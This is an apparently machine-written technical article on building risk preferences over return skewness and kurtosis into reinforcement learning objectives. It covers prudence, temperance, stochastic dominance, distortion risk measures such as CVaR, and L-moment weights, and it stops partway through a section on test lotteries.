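# Imposing preferences over skewness and kurtosis in reinforcement learning

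## Skewness, kurtosis and the attitudes towards them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The return is random because the environment, and often the policy, involves chance, so the same policy may collect 10 in one episode and 2 in the next.

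Standard reinforcement learning methods look for the policy with the highest expected return. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that such an agent is indifferent between a certain payoff of 100 and a coin flip that pays 0 or 200. A penalty on variance separates these two options, but it can't separate two policies with the same mean and variance when one occasionally fails badly and the other occasionally does very well. Imposing preferences over skewness and kurtosis means writing the training objective to account for such differences. Two families of objectives do this: distortion risk measures, which reweight the good and bad parts of the return distribution, and objectives that add explicit terms for variance, skewness and kurtosis. Judging either family requires a clear idea of what it means to prefer one shape of distribution to another, which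 economists worked out for lotteries well before it was used to train agents.

### Moments

The nth central moment of a random return X with mean μ is the average of (X − μ)ⁿ. The second is the variance, and its square root is the standard deviation σ. Skewness is the third central moment divided by σ³, and kurtosis is the fourth divided by σ⁴. The division removes the units, so doubling every reward changes neither skewness nor kurtosis.

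Cubing a deviation keeps its sign, so returns far below the mean pull skewness down and returns far above push it up. Negative skewness typically goes with a long left tail, where most episodes are decent and a few are disasters. Raising a deviation to the fourth power drops the sign and magnifies large deviations, so kurtosis is high when most returns are near the mean and a few are very far from it on either side. A normal distribution has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3. Some authors subtract the 3 and report "excess" kurtosis, but the figures here keep it. The lowest possible kurtosis is 1, the value for a fair coin flip between two values.

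### Prudence and temperance

A risk-averse agent dislikes spread, so it would rather receive the average outcome for certain than face a gamble with that average. Prudence and temperance are the corresponding third- and fourth-order attitudes. Miles Kimball coined the term prudence in 1990, in work on saving, to describe people who save more when their future income becomes riskier. *Putting Risk in its Proper Place* (Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger, 2005) replaced such behavioural descriptions with choices between simple lotteries, in which an agent has to bear a given set of harms and can only choose which outcomes to attach them to.

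For prudence, the harms are a sure loss k and a zero-mean risk ε, and there are two equally likely states. The agent can take one harm in each state, or both in the same state and nothing in the other. A prudent agent always takes one in each. In other words, if one state is already worse than the other and a zero-mean risk is unavoidable, the prudent agent bears it in the better state. For temperance, the harms are two independent zero-mean risks. A temperate agent would rather face one risk in each state than both in one state and none in the other.

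The word "always" in both definitions means that the preference must hold at every starting level, for every size of loss and for every zero-mean risk, including skewed ones. A single choice can therefore disprove that an agent is prudent but cannot prove it.

*Risk Apportionment* (Eeckhoudt, Laeven and Schlesinger, 2017) starts from a return of 2 or 3, each with probability 1/2, and adds a risk that lowers the return by 2 with probability 1/3 and raises it by 1 with probability 2/3. If the risk falls in the bad state, the 2 becomes 0 or 3. This is lottery A, which gives 0 with probability 1/6 and 3 with probability 5/6. If the risk falls in the good state, the 3 becomes 1 or 4. This is lottery B, which gives 1 with probability 1/6, 2 with probability 1/2 and 4 with probability 1/3. A prudent agent prefers B to A.

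The second pair uses two independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. Lottery C puts one flip in each of two equally likely states, so the outcome is always +1 or −1. Lottery D puts both flips in one state and none in the other. The two flips cancel half the time when they occur, so the outcome of D is 0 with probability 3/4 and +2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each. A temperate agent chooses C. *Moment characterization of higher-order risk preferences* (Ebert, 2010) illustrates temperance with the same pair, with 2 added to every outcome.

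| Lottery | Outcomes (probabilities) | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (1/6), 3 (5/6) | 2.5 | 1.25 | −1.79 | 4.20 |
| B | 1 (1/6), 2 (1/2), 4 (1/3) | 2.5 | 1.25 | +0.36 | 1.64 |
| C | −1 (1/2), +1 (1/2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | −2 (1/8), 0 (3/4), +2 (1/8) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

An agent that considers only mean and variance cannot choose within either pair. C and D also have the same skewness, so the choice between them depends only on kurtosis.

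The definitions say nothing about how the agent arrives at its choices. If it maximises expected utility, that is, the average of some function u of the return, they turn into conditions on the derivatives of u. Risk aversion is u″ ≤ 0. For prudence, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger work with the utility premium of a risk, w(x) = E u(x + ε) − u(x), which is the change in expected utility from adding ε to a level x. Lotteries A and B differ only in whether the risk lands on 2 or on 3, so

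E u(B) − E u(A) = ½ (w(3) − w(2)).

The agent prefers B when the risk lowers expected utility less at 3 than at 2. For that to hold at all levels, w must never fall as x rises. Its slope is E u′(x + ε) − u′(x), and by Jensen's inequality this is non-negative for every zero-mean risk exactly when u′ is convex, which means u‴ ≥ 0. With u(x) = −e^(−x), for example, the premium is about −0.231 at 2 and −0.085 at 3, and the expected utility of B is higher by 0.073. A quadratic utility has u‴ = 0, so an agent with such a utility is indifferent between A and B even if it is strongly risk averse.

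Temperance takes the same step once more. The advantage of C over D is

E u(C) − E u(D) = −½ (E w(ε₂) − w(0)),

where w is now the premium of the first coin flip and ε₂ is the second. The right-hand side is non-negative for every pair of risks when w is concave, and that requires u⁗ ≤ 0. The usual textbook utilities (logarithm, square root, negative exponential) have derivatives that alternate in sign, so an agent with one of these is risk averse, prudent and temperate all at once. Nothing forces the attitudes to come together, though. With u(x) = eˣ every derivative is positive, and the agent loves risk, is prudent and is intemperate.

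### Stochastic dominance

Another way to describe these attitudes is to ask when one distribution is better than another for every agent of a given kind. The answers form a ladder of orderings called stochastic dominance. X dominates Y at first order if, for every threshold, X is no more likely than Y to fall below it; everyone who prefers more to less then prefers X. At second order the comparison is between average shortfalls below each threshold, at third order between average squared shortfalls, and at fourth order between average cubed shortfalls. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model*, give the general condition for returns no larger than some bound b. For n of 2 or more, X dominates Y at order n when

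E (η − X)₊ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ E (η − Y)₊ⁿ⁻¹ for every threshold η up to b,

where the subscript + means that returns above the threshold count as zero shortfall, and when in addition E (b − X)ᵏ ≤ E (b − Y)ᵏ for each k from 1 to n − 1. Dominance at one order implies dominance at all the later ones.

In pair A/B, the average shortfall below 2 is 1/3 for A and 1/6 for B, but below 3 it is 1/2 for A and 5/6 for B. Neither lottery therefore dominates the other at second order, and risk-averse agents can reasonably disagree about them. B dominates A at third order, because the average squared shortfall below 3 is 3/2 for A and 7/6 for B, and B does at least as well on this measure at every other threshold. In pair C/D, neither lottery dominates at third order, because the average squared shortfall below 1 is 2 for C and 1.875 for D, whereas below −1 it is zero for C and positive for D. C dominates D only at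 fourth order, which compares cubed shortfalls.

Wang and Wu call an agent prudent if it never ranks a lottery above one that dominates it in the third order. This is stronger than Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger's definition because it also requires the agent to prefer more to less and to dislike spread. For an expected-utility agent, the first three derivatives of u must alternate in sign, where they exist, while Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger's definition only requires the third to be non-negative. For pairs that agree in mean and variance, like A and B, both definitions imply the same ranking for an expected-utility agent.

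### Why prudence is not a taste for skewness

The table suggests that a prudent agent likes skewness and a temperate one dislikes kurtosis, which is partly true. *An experimental methodology testing for prudence and third-order preferences* (Ebert and Wiesen, 2009) shows that in any pair built from a sure loss k and a zero-mean risk ε, the prudent choice has the higher skewness, by exactly 3k E(ε²) / 2σ³. For A and B, where k is 1 and E(ε²) is 2, the difference is 2.15, from −1.79 to +0.36. Ebert extends the result to all higher odd moments.

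The gap in kurtosis, however, is 2k E(ε³) / σ⁴, so its sign depends on which way the risk itself is skewed. In pair A/B the risk is skewed to the left, and the prudent choice B also has the lower kurtosis. Suppose the risk is reversed, so that it adds 2 with probability 1/3 and subtracts 1 with probability 2/3. Bearing it in the good state gives 2 with probability 5/6 and 5 with probability 1/6. Bearing it in the bad state gives 1 with probability 1/3, 3 with probability 1/2 and 4 with probability 1/6. Prudence still requires the good state, which still has the higher skewness (+1.79 against −0.36), but now also has the higher kurtosis (4.20 against 1.64). An agent that scores lotteries by skewness minus kurtosis likes skewness and would pick B from the original pair, but it would make the imprudent choice here, which scores −2.00 against −2.41.

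Conversely, prudent agents sometimes reject skewness. In *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference* (1992), Brockett and Kahane prove that an investor with any common risk-averse utility may prefer a project with a lower mean, higher variance and lower positive skewness. One of their examples, reproduced in *Subjective Skewness of Return as an Explanation of the Optimal Choice*, compares two gambles. The first pays 2.45 or 7.49 with nearly equal probability. The second pays nothing with probability 0.12, 4.947 with probability 0.75 and 10 with probability 0.13. The second has a higher mean (5.00 against 4.90), a lower variance (6.25 against 6.35) and slightly more skewness (0.064 against 0.056). Square-root utility, which is prudent, nevertheless favours the first, 2.13 to 2.08, because the chance of receiving nothing outweighs the second gamble's advantages in mean, variance and skewness.

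Skewness can fail to detect asymmetry. Ebert gives a lottery that pays 0 with probability 5/16, 2 with probability 10/16 and 4 with probability 1/16. Its mirror image pays 3, 1 and −1 with the same probabilities. Both have a mean of 1.5, and the first has the longer right tail, but the third central moment of each is zero. Their central moments first differ at the fifth.

Skewness is a single number computed from one distribution, whereas prudence is a rule for choosing between two whole distributions. When one lottery dominates another at third order and shares its mean and variance, the prudent choice has at least as much skewness, but a lottery with more skewness does not necessarily dominate. Temperance and kurtosis are related in much the same way. Ebert shows that the temperate choice always has the lower fourth moment, but its fifth moment may be higher or lower. When the risks are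 skewed in opposite directions, Ebert conjectures but does not prove that all its later even moments are lower too. A designer therefore has to decide whether a policy should have higher measured skewness or meet the harder requirement of never making an imprudent choice.

### How common the attitudes are in people

Whether a prudent agent is desirable depends on the use, but human attitudes are a natural reference point. In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) tested 658 pupils, nearly all between 10 and 18, in four German schools. Each pupil made 18 choices, for real money, between a sure amount and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. From these choices they worked out six certainty equivalents for each pupil (a certainty equivalent is the sure amount the pupil values as much as the lottery), fitted a smooth utility curve through them and calculated its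 derivatives. By this measure, 70% were risk averse, 67% prudent and 57% temperate. A rougher measure, computed directly from three of the certainty equivalents, classified 88% as prudent.

The figure for temperance warrants more caution than the figure for prudence. It comes from the fourth derivative of a curve through eight points, two of them fixed in advance, and the median pupil was only slightly temperate. Temperance also had a correlation of 0.87 with risk aversion, so the data contain little independent information about it. The correlation between prudence and risk aversion was lower, at 0.56.

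Studies that use the lottery pairs directly, without assuming expected utility, give similar results. Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2011), in *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions*, gave such pairs to 3,457 members of a representative Dutch panel and to 109 students. In both groups, most decisions were prudent and most were temperate, though temperance was less common. Ebert and Wiesen found that 65% of choices were prudent, but only 34 of their 72 subjects chose prudently often enough to be classified as prudent. Their subjects chose prudently more often when the risk was left-skewed, which would not be expected from a preference for skewness alone.

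Measured attitudes depend a good deal on how the risks are presented. *On the Robustness of Higher Order Risk Preferences* cites two experiments in which a majority of subjects were intemperate, and another in which the evidence for general temperance disappeared when subjects saw only the final outcomes and probabilities instead of nested lotteries. Prudence is widespread when people read a description of the odds, but *Experiencing risk* reports no evidence of it when they have to learn the odds by experience. On the whole, the evidence from people gives a designer decent grounds for imposing prudence and rather weak grounds for imposing temperance.

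### Weighting quantiles and learning distributions

A utility function bends the outcomes and leaves the probabilities alone. Distortion risk measures do the opposite. They belong to what Menahem Yaari in 1987 called the dual theory of choice. Take an increasing function g with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, pass the cumulative probabilities F of the return through it, and compute the mean of the distribution that results:

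ρ(X) = ∫ x dg(F(x)) = ∫₀¹ φ(p) Q(p) dp.

Here Q(p) is the quantile at p, the return that a share p of episodes does not exceed. The derivative of g, φ, is called the spectrum and gives the weight on each quantile. If φ is constant, ρ is the ordinary mean. If φ never increases, bad returns weigh at least as much as good ones, and ρ is a spectral risk measure. The best-known example is conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level α, its spectrum is 1/α on the lowest share α of returns and zero above, so CVaR is the average of those returns. The worst third of lottery A consists of the outcome 0, which has probability 1/6, and another 1/6 of probability at 3, so its CVaR at level 1/3 is 1.5. Prudence and temperance have counterparts in this family: dual prudence, which concerns the curvature of φ, and dual temperance, which concerns the curvature of φ's slope.

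Authors differ in which probability they distort. Eeckhoudt and colleagues distort the probability of falling at or below a value, as above, while Wang and Wu distort the probability of exceeding it, which turns a concave function into a convex one. Rawat combines a general formula of the second kind with a CVaR function of the first kind. Taken literally, this combination would average the best share α of returns.

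To apply such weights, the agent has to know more about its return than the mean. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole probability distribution of the return for each state and action. The return from now on has the same distribution as the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state and action, so the agent can improve its estimate of one distribution from its estimates of others, much as ordinary methods do with averages. Marc Bellemare and colleagues proved in 2017, as Rawat recounts, that repeating this update for a fixed policy brings the estimates ever closer to the true distributions. If the update also switches to the action with the highest mean at each step, the means still converge, but the rest of the distribution, including its skewness and kurtosis, may not.

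## What a distortion risk measure says about skewness and kurtosis

A distortion risk measure only reweights quantiles, so any attitude to asymmetry or heavy tails must come from the shape of the spectrum φ. The derivatives of φ determine which of two matched lotteries an agent chooses. A different calculation, based on L-moments, gives the separate weights that φ puts on spread, asymmetry and tail heaviness.

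### Yaari's dual theory

Expected utility rests on the independence axiom, which says that an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a coin flip between X and a third lottery Z to a coin flip between Y and Z. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) replaces this axiom with one that mixes payments directly instead of probabilities. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) builds the theory into an agent for Atari games and states the new axiom in terms of quantile functions. An agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer an average of the quantile functions of X and Z to the same average for Y and Z. Such an agent behaves as if it maximised a distortion risk measure ρ.

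The value of ρ is linear in the outcomes. Doubling every return doubles it, and adding 5 to every return adds 5. Under expected utility, an agent can only be averse to risk if extra reward matters less to it when it already has a lot. The dual theory doesn't require this, because aversion to spread comes from a concave g, that is, from a φ that never increases. Eeckhoudt and colleagues point out a drawback of linearity, which is that an investor of this kind never diversifies between a stock and a safe bond, but puts everything into whichever has the higher distorted mean.

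If g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, the value of a lottery is the expected minimum of m independent draws from it, because all m draws exceed x with probability (1 − F(x))ᵐ. These expected minimums are called the dual moments, and they play the role in this theory that the mean, variance and higher moments play under expected utility. To avoid a small risk, an expected-utility agent would pay a premium proportional to the variance multiplied by −u″/u′. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2018), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, derive the dual counterpart, in which −g″/g′ replaces −u″/u′ and what they call the maxiance, the expected maximum of two draws minus the mean, replaces the variance. For a risk with mean zero, the maxiance is the second dual moment with its sign changed.

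Dual (or inverse) stochastic dominance compares quantile functions, whereas ordinary stochastic dominance compares cumulative probabilities. Let Q₂(q) be the area under the quantile function from 0 to q, and Q₃(q) the area under Q₂ from 0 to q. Q₂(q) is q times the CVaR at level q, so second-degree dominance means having at least as high a CVaR at every level, which is the same as ordinary second-order dominance. For X to dominate Y at the third degree, X's mean, second dual moment and Q₃ at every q must be at least as high as Y's. From the third degree on, the dual and ordinary orderings can disagree.

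### Squeezing and anti-squeezing

Eeckhoudt and colleagues explain the higher derivatives of g in terms of choices, using two operations on equally likely outcomes. A squeeze moves two outcomes towards each other by equal amounts, and an anti-squeeze moves them apart by equal amounts, so both preserve the mean. A risk-averse agent likes a squeeze and dislikes an anti-squeeze. Third-order preferences concern where the agent would rather have the squeeze if it must also accept an equal anti-squeeze elsewhere.

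A lottery pays 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and each squeeze or anti-squeeze moves two of these outcomes by 1/3 each. Squeezing the two lower outcomes and then anti-squeezing the two upper ones gives lottery L, which pays 4/3, 4/3 or 13/3. Anti-squeezing the two lower outcomes and then squeezing the two upper ones gives lottery H, which pays 2/3, 8/3 or 11/3. Both lotteries have a mean of 7/3 and a second dual moment of 5/3. An agent is dually prudent if it chooses the lottery with the low squeeze in every pair built this way.

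The condition on g follows from a short calculation. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights on the worst, middle and best outcomes, so that w₁ = g(1/3) − g(0), and so on. L differs from H by +2/3, −4/3 and +2/3, which makes the difference in value

ρ(L) − ρ(H) = ⅔ (w₁ − 2w₂ + w₃) = ⅔ (g(1) − 3g(2/3) + 3g(1/3) − g(0)).

The last bracket is a third difference of g. In a lottery with more outcomes, the same change can affect any three neighbours, so dual prudence requires this difference to be non-negative at every set of four equally spaced probabilities. For a smooth g, that means g‴ ≥ 0, or equivalently φ″ ≥ 0. The weights then fall steeply among the bad outcomes and level off among the good ones, so the agent values a squeeze more among the bad outcomes.

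L also has the higher variance (2.00 against 1.56) and the higher skewness (+0.71 against −0.38). Prudent expected-utility agents can therefore disagree about the pair, and those who care more about spread than about asymmetry choose H. Dual prudence thus differs from ordinary prudence. As Wang and Wu recount, the only smooth distortion that respects ordinary third-order dominance is the one that gives the mean.

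The fourth-order construction applies the favourable third-order change to the three lowest outcomes and its opposite to the three highest. Starting from 1, 2, 4 and 7 with equal probability, steps of 1/4 give 1.25, 1.25, 4.75 and 6.75. Swapping the two changes gives 0.75, 2.75, 3.25 and 7.25. An agent is dually temperate if it always chooses the first kind of lottery, and the condition for this is g⁗ ≤ 0, or φ‴ ≤ 0. The two lotteries have the same mean, variance, and second and third dual moments. The dually temperate choice has lower kurtosis (1.34 against 2.06) but also lower skewness (0.26 against 0.60), so here too ordinary prudence and temperance don't determine which lottery an agent prefers. In general, Eeckhoudt and colleagues prove that the preference at order m holds exactly when (−1)ᵐ⁻¹ times the mth derivative of g is non-negative.

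They also show how dual prudence affects the effort an agent puts into making a fixed loss less likely. Adding an independent coin flip makes the rest of the agent's wealth uncertain. If the agent would have left the probability of loss at one half or more without the flip, dual prudence makes it put in more effort with the flip.

### The common spectra

The table gives the spectra that appear most often in reinforcement learning, with their second and third derivatives. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) lists all six spectra. In the row for the Wang transform, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, f is its density, and z = Φ⁻¹(p).

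| Spectrum | φ(p) | φ″ | φ‴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | 1/α up to α, then 0 | not convex at the step | undefined at the step |
| Mean-CVaR, share ω on the mean | ω + (1 − ω) × the CVaR spectrum | not convex at the step | undefined at the step |
| Exponential, k > 0 | k e^(−kp) / (1 − e^(−k)) | k²φ, positive | −k³φ, negative |
| Expected minimum of n draws | n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ | n(n−1)(n−2)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻³ | −n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻⁴ |
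| Proportional hazard, 0 < b < 1 | b pᵇ⁻¹ | b(1−b)(2−b) pᵇ⁻³, positive | −b(1−b)(2−b)(3−b) pᵇ⁻⁴, negative |
| Wang transform, β > 0 | e^(−βz − β²/2) | β(β − z)φ / f(z)² | βφ((β − z)(2z − β) − 1) / f(z)³ |

The exponential and proportional hazard spectra are dually prudent and dually temperate at every setting, but the proportional hazard spectrum is hard to estimate because it puts unlimited weight on the very worst quantiles. The expected minimum of two draws is neutral at both orders because its φ is a straight line. With three draws, the measure is dually prudent and neutral about temperance, and with four or more it is dually prudent and dually temperate. Moghimi and Ku call this family dual power and also allow suitable non-integer values of n, the number of draws. A value between 1 and 2 makes the agent dually imprudent, and a value between 2 and 3 makes it dually prudent but dually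 intemperate.

CVaR doesn't always give the dually prudent ranking, because it weights quantiles by a step function, which isn't convex. For lotteries L and H, CVaR at level 1/3 is 1.33 for L and 0.67 for H, which is the dually prudent ranking. At level 2/3 it is 1.33 for L and 1.67 for H, which reverses the ranking. A low level can also fail. If the same change affects the three worst of six equally likely outcomes, the cutoff at 1/3 falls just after the second of them, and CVaR ranks the imprudent choice higher. For any level α, there is a lottery in which the cutoff causes this error.

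Adding the mean to CVaR leaves the step in its quantile weights in place, and averaging CVaR over a few levels replaces it with several steps. A continuous mixture of levels can avoid these steps. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* notes that every spectral risk measure is a mixture of CVaRs over different levels.

That paper (2020) calls CVaR "expected shortfall". The mixture's density at level α is m(α) = −αφ′(α), so the agent is dually prudent when m(α)/α never increases. For example, the expected minimum of three draws is the mixture with density 6α(1 − α).

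The Wang transform makes the agent dually prudent over only part of the return distribution. It looks like a smooth and harmless penalty on spread because, for normally distributed returns, it equals the mean minus β standard deviations, a result that *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) states for losses. Its φ is convex only where z ≤ β, or up to the quantile Φ(β). With β = 0.75, that covers the worst 77% of returns. Among the best 23%, φ falls steeply towards zero and the agent is dually imprudent. The agent is dually temperate for any β up to about 2.83, because the product (β − z)(2z − β), which determines the sign of φ‴, never exceeds β²/8.

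### From spectra to L-moments

Derivatives of φ give a yes or no answer, and a designer will usually also want to know how much. L-moments supply this, because they measure the shape of a distribution in a way that is linear in its quantiles, as ρ itself is. The first L-moment, λ₁, is the mean. The others come from small groups of independent draws, put in ascending order:

- λ₂ is half the expected gap between two draws.
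- λ₃ is a third of the expected difference between the upper gap and the lower gap among three draws.
- λ₄ is a quarter of the expected value of the distance between the outer two of four draws minus three times the distance between the inner two.

*Regional frequency analysis*, by Hosking and Wallis, explains λ₃ and λ₄ by comparing the gaps between draws. If a distribution has a long right tail, the highest of three draws tends to be further from the middle one than the lowest is, so λ₃ is positive. If it has a sharp peak and long tails, the outer two of four draws tend to be far apart compared with the inner two, so λ₄ is large. Dividing λ₃ and λ₄ by λ₂ gives L-skewness and L-kurtosis, which lie between −1 and 1. Both are 0 for a uniform distribution. A normal distribution has an L-skewness of 0 and an L-kurtosis of about 0.123.

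L-skewness and L-kurtosis differ from ordinary skewness and kurtosis by more than a change of units. *Gini representations of skewness, kurtosis and higher-order moments* (Dufour, Taamouti and Tong, 2026) shows that the ordinary third central moment can also be written with three draws, as the expected value of (X₁ − X₃)(X₁ − X₂)². This formula multiplies the gaps between draws, while λ₃ only adds and subtracts them, so a single extreme return has far more influence on the ordinary measure. The two measures can also disagree, as they do for the four-outcome lotteries above, which have identical L-skewness but ordinary skewness of 0.26 and 0.60. Still, L-skewness (λ₃/λ₂) does measure asymmetry. *Some theoretical results concerning L-moments* (Hosking) proves that it never falls when an increasing convex transformation stretches the upper part of a distribution relative to the lower part. The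 corresponding result for L-kurtosis covers only symmetric distributions.

The link to φ runs through the shifted Legendre polynomials, which are

P₀ = 1, P₁ = 2p − 1, P₂ = 6p² − 6p + 1, P₃ = 20p³ − 30p² + 12p − 1,

and so on. The rth L-moment is the integral of Q(p)Pᵣ₋₁(p) from 0 to 1. The polynomials are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones integrates to zero, and the square of Pᵣ₋₁ integrates to 1/(2r − 1), as Schindl, Fry and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Trends as a Spectrum*, set out. Hosking proves that if the variance is finite, these facts allow the quantile function to be rebuilt from its L-moments:

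Q(p) = λ₁ + 3λ₂P₁(p) + 5λ₃P₂(p) + 7λ₄P₃(p) + …

Multiplying by φ and integrating gives

ρ(X) = λ₁ + c₂λ₂ + c₃λ₃ + c₄λ₄ + …, with cᵣ = (2r − 1) ∫ φ(p)Pᵣ₋₁(p) dp.

This holds whenever φ² has a finite integral, which is true of every spectrum in the table except the proportional hazard spectrum with b of 1/2 or less. Each spectrum therefore puts a definite weight on every L-moment. A negative c₂ means an aversion to spread, a positive c₃ means a preference for right skew, and a negative c₄ means an aversion to heavy tails.

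For a smooth, bounded φ, integrating by parts connects these weights to the dual attitudes:

c₃ = (5/2) ∫ p²(1 − p)² φ″(p) dp and c₄ = (7/6) ∫ p³(1 − p)³ φ‴(p) dp.

A dually prudent agent always has c₃ ≥ 0, and a dually temperate agent always has c₄ ≤ 0. The converse is false. For example, c₃ is an average of the curvature of φ, with most of the weight near the median, so a spectrum can be concave over some range and still have a positive c₃.

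| Objective | Weight on λ₂ | Weight on λ₃ | Weight on λ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −2.70 | +3.60 | −3.47 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | −2.25 | +1.88 | −0.33 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | −1.50 | 0 | +0.88 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.63 | −0.11 |
| Exponential, k = 5 | −1.84 | +1.32 | −0.60 |
| Proportional hazard, b = 2/3 | −0.60 | +0.50 | −0.45 |
| Wang, β = 0.75 | −1.21 | +0.72 | −0.63 |
| Expected minimum of 2 draws | −1 | 0 | 0 |
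| Expected minimum of 3 draws | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Expected minimum of 4 draws | −1.8 | +1 | −0.2 |

A positive weight on λ₃ does not imply dual prudence everywhere. For example, the Wang transform's weight on λ₃ is clearly positive, but the transform is dually imprudent among the best returns.

The sign of a weight also depends on how a paper writes its distortion. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice, uses a weighting function that exaggerates the probability of both extremes. Eeckhoudt and colleagues note that its third derivative is positive with the parameters usually fitted to people. Dabney and colleagues use the same formula to sample quantiles. They draw a number τ uniformly between 0 and 1, transform it with the formula, and look up the quantile at the result. The transformation is then the inverse of g, so it draws samples away from the extremes, and the weight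 on λ₃ changes from positive to negative. Sign conventions for parameters vary as well. In both Moghimi and Ku and Dabney and colleagues, the Wang parameter has to be negative for a risk-averse agent.

### Where CVaR changes sign

For CVaR the integrals have simple closed forms:

c₂ = −3(1 − α), c₃ = 5(1 − α)(1 − 2α), c₄ = −7(1 − α)(5α² − 5α + 1).

CVaR penalises spread at every level α below 1, but it rewards positive skewness only below α = 0.5. The skewness weight c₃ is zero at 0.5 and negative between 0.5 and 1. The weight on λ₄ changes sign at about 0.28 and 0.72, so CVaR rewards heavy tails between those levels and penalises them outside. Mean-CVaR multiplies all these weights by 1 − ω, which makes them smaller but doesn't change the levels at which they change sign.

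Two distributions illustrate the first reversal. Suppose one policy has exponentially distributed returns with mean 1, so most returns are modest and a few are very high. Another policy has the mirror image, 2 minus such a return, so most returns are decent and a few are terrible. Both have mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

| CVaR level | Long right tail | Long left tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −1.30 |
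| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

At level 0.75, an agent that maximises CVaR picks the policy with occasional disasters. CVaR at that level leaves out the best quarter of returns, which contributes much of the right-tailed policy's mean. Moghimi and Ku cite this neglect of good outcomes, known as "blindness to success", as a reason to use other spectra. At level 0.5, any distribution and its mirror image about the mean have exactly the same CVaR, because the average of the worst half is as far below the mean as the average of the best half is above it.

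Whether an agent that maximises CVaR avoids or seeks heavy tails depends on the level. This can be seen by comparing a uniform distribution with a normal one, which has heavier tails, when both have mean 0 and λ₂ = 1. At level 0.1, CVaR is −2.70 for the uniform and −3.11 for the normal, so the agent prefers the uniform. At 0.5, the values are −1.50 and −1.41, so it prefers the normal. At 0.9, they are −0.30 and −0.35, so it prefers the uniform again. The preference reverses at middling levels because, with λ₂ fixed, a distribution with longer tails has a tighter centre, and at those levels the centre affects CVaR more than the tails do.

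A designer who sets α to a low level such as 0.1 to guard against disasters gets the expected signs for both skewness and kurtosis. But one parameter controls all three weights, so raising α to 0.5 to make the agent less cautious also removes its preference for positive skewness and turns its dislike of heavy tails into a mild attraction. CVaR also puts weight on λ₅ and beyond, and these weights can be large. At α = 0.1 the weight on λ₅ is still 2.40, so CVaR is not well described as a penalty on three or four features of the distribution.

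### Designing a spectrum

The expansion also works in reverse. To obtain chosen weights b₂, b₃ and b₄, and zero on every later L-moment, set

φ(p) = 1 + b₂P₁(p) + b₃P₂(p) + b₄P₃(p).

By orthogonality, ρ is then exactly λ₁ + b₂λ₂ + b₃λ₃ + b₄λ₄. For example, b₂ = −1, b₃ = 0.3 and b₄ = 0 give φ(p) = 2.3 − 3.8p + 1.8p². This function falls from 2.3 at the worst return to 0.3 at the best, so the agent is risk averse, and it is convex, so the agent is also dually prudent. Training with an objective like this needs only small groups of sampled returns.

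Not every choice of weights is allowed. A φ that dips below zero would reward the agent for making some of its returns worse, and a φ that rises anywhere would make it risk seeking there. For a quadratic spectrum (b₄ = 0), the slope is 2b₂ + b₃(12p − 6). This is a straight line in p, so checking both ends is enough, and the slope is never positive exactly when

|b₃| ≤ |b₂|/3, with b₂ ≤ 0.

The weight on asymmetry, b₃, can't exceed a third of the weight on spread, |b₂|. Because φ must also be non-negative at p = 1, |b₂| can be at most 1 + b₃. Together, these limits allow at most 3/2 for |b₂| and 1/2 for b₃. The spectrum 3(1 − p)², which gives the expected minimum of three draws, reaches both maxima, and no other risk-averse quadratic spectrum puts as much weight on asymmetry.

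Adding a cubic term to φ raises the limit on the weight on λ₃. If φ has to be non-increasing, dually prudent and dually temperate, then in absolute value the weight on λ₃ can reach 5/9 of the weight on λ₂, provided that the weight on λ₄ is a fifth of the weight on λ₃. The expected minimum of four draws has exactly these ratios, with weights of −1.8 on λ₂, +1 on λ₃ and −0.2 on λ₄.

The ratio of c₃ to |c₂| stays below 5/3 for every spectral risk measure. For CVaR it is (5/3)(1 − 2α), and a mixture of CVaRs can't have a higher ratio than its most extreme component. A risk-averse agent in this family can therefore reward asymmetry only if it also penalises spread at least three fifths as much. To reward asymmetry alone, a designer has to let φ increase somewhere. The spectrum 1 + b₃P₂(p), with b₃ between 0 and 2, is non-negative, dually prudent and neutral towards λ₂, but it is U-shaped, so the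 agent overweights its best returns as well as its worst and will accept more spread among the good outcomes.

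## Why distortion risk measures cannot guarantee prudence

An agent is prudent in the ordinary sense if it prefers to bear an unavoidable risk in the better state. An agent that maximises a dually prudent risk measure can still make choices that are imprudent in this sense. Changing the measure's spectrum can fix some of these choices, but the only distortion risk measures that guarantee prudence are the mean, the worst possible return and mixtures of the two.

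### Verdicts on the two test pairs

B is the prudent choice in pair A/B. B's quantiles are 1 higher than A's over the worst sixth of returns, 1 lower over the next half, and 1 higher over the best third. A distortion measure therefore ranks B higher exactly when less than half of φ's weight lies between p = 1/6 and p = 2/3.

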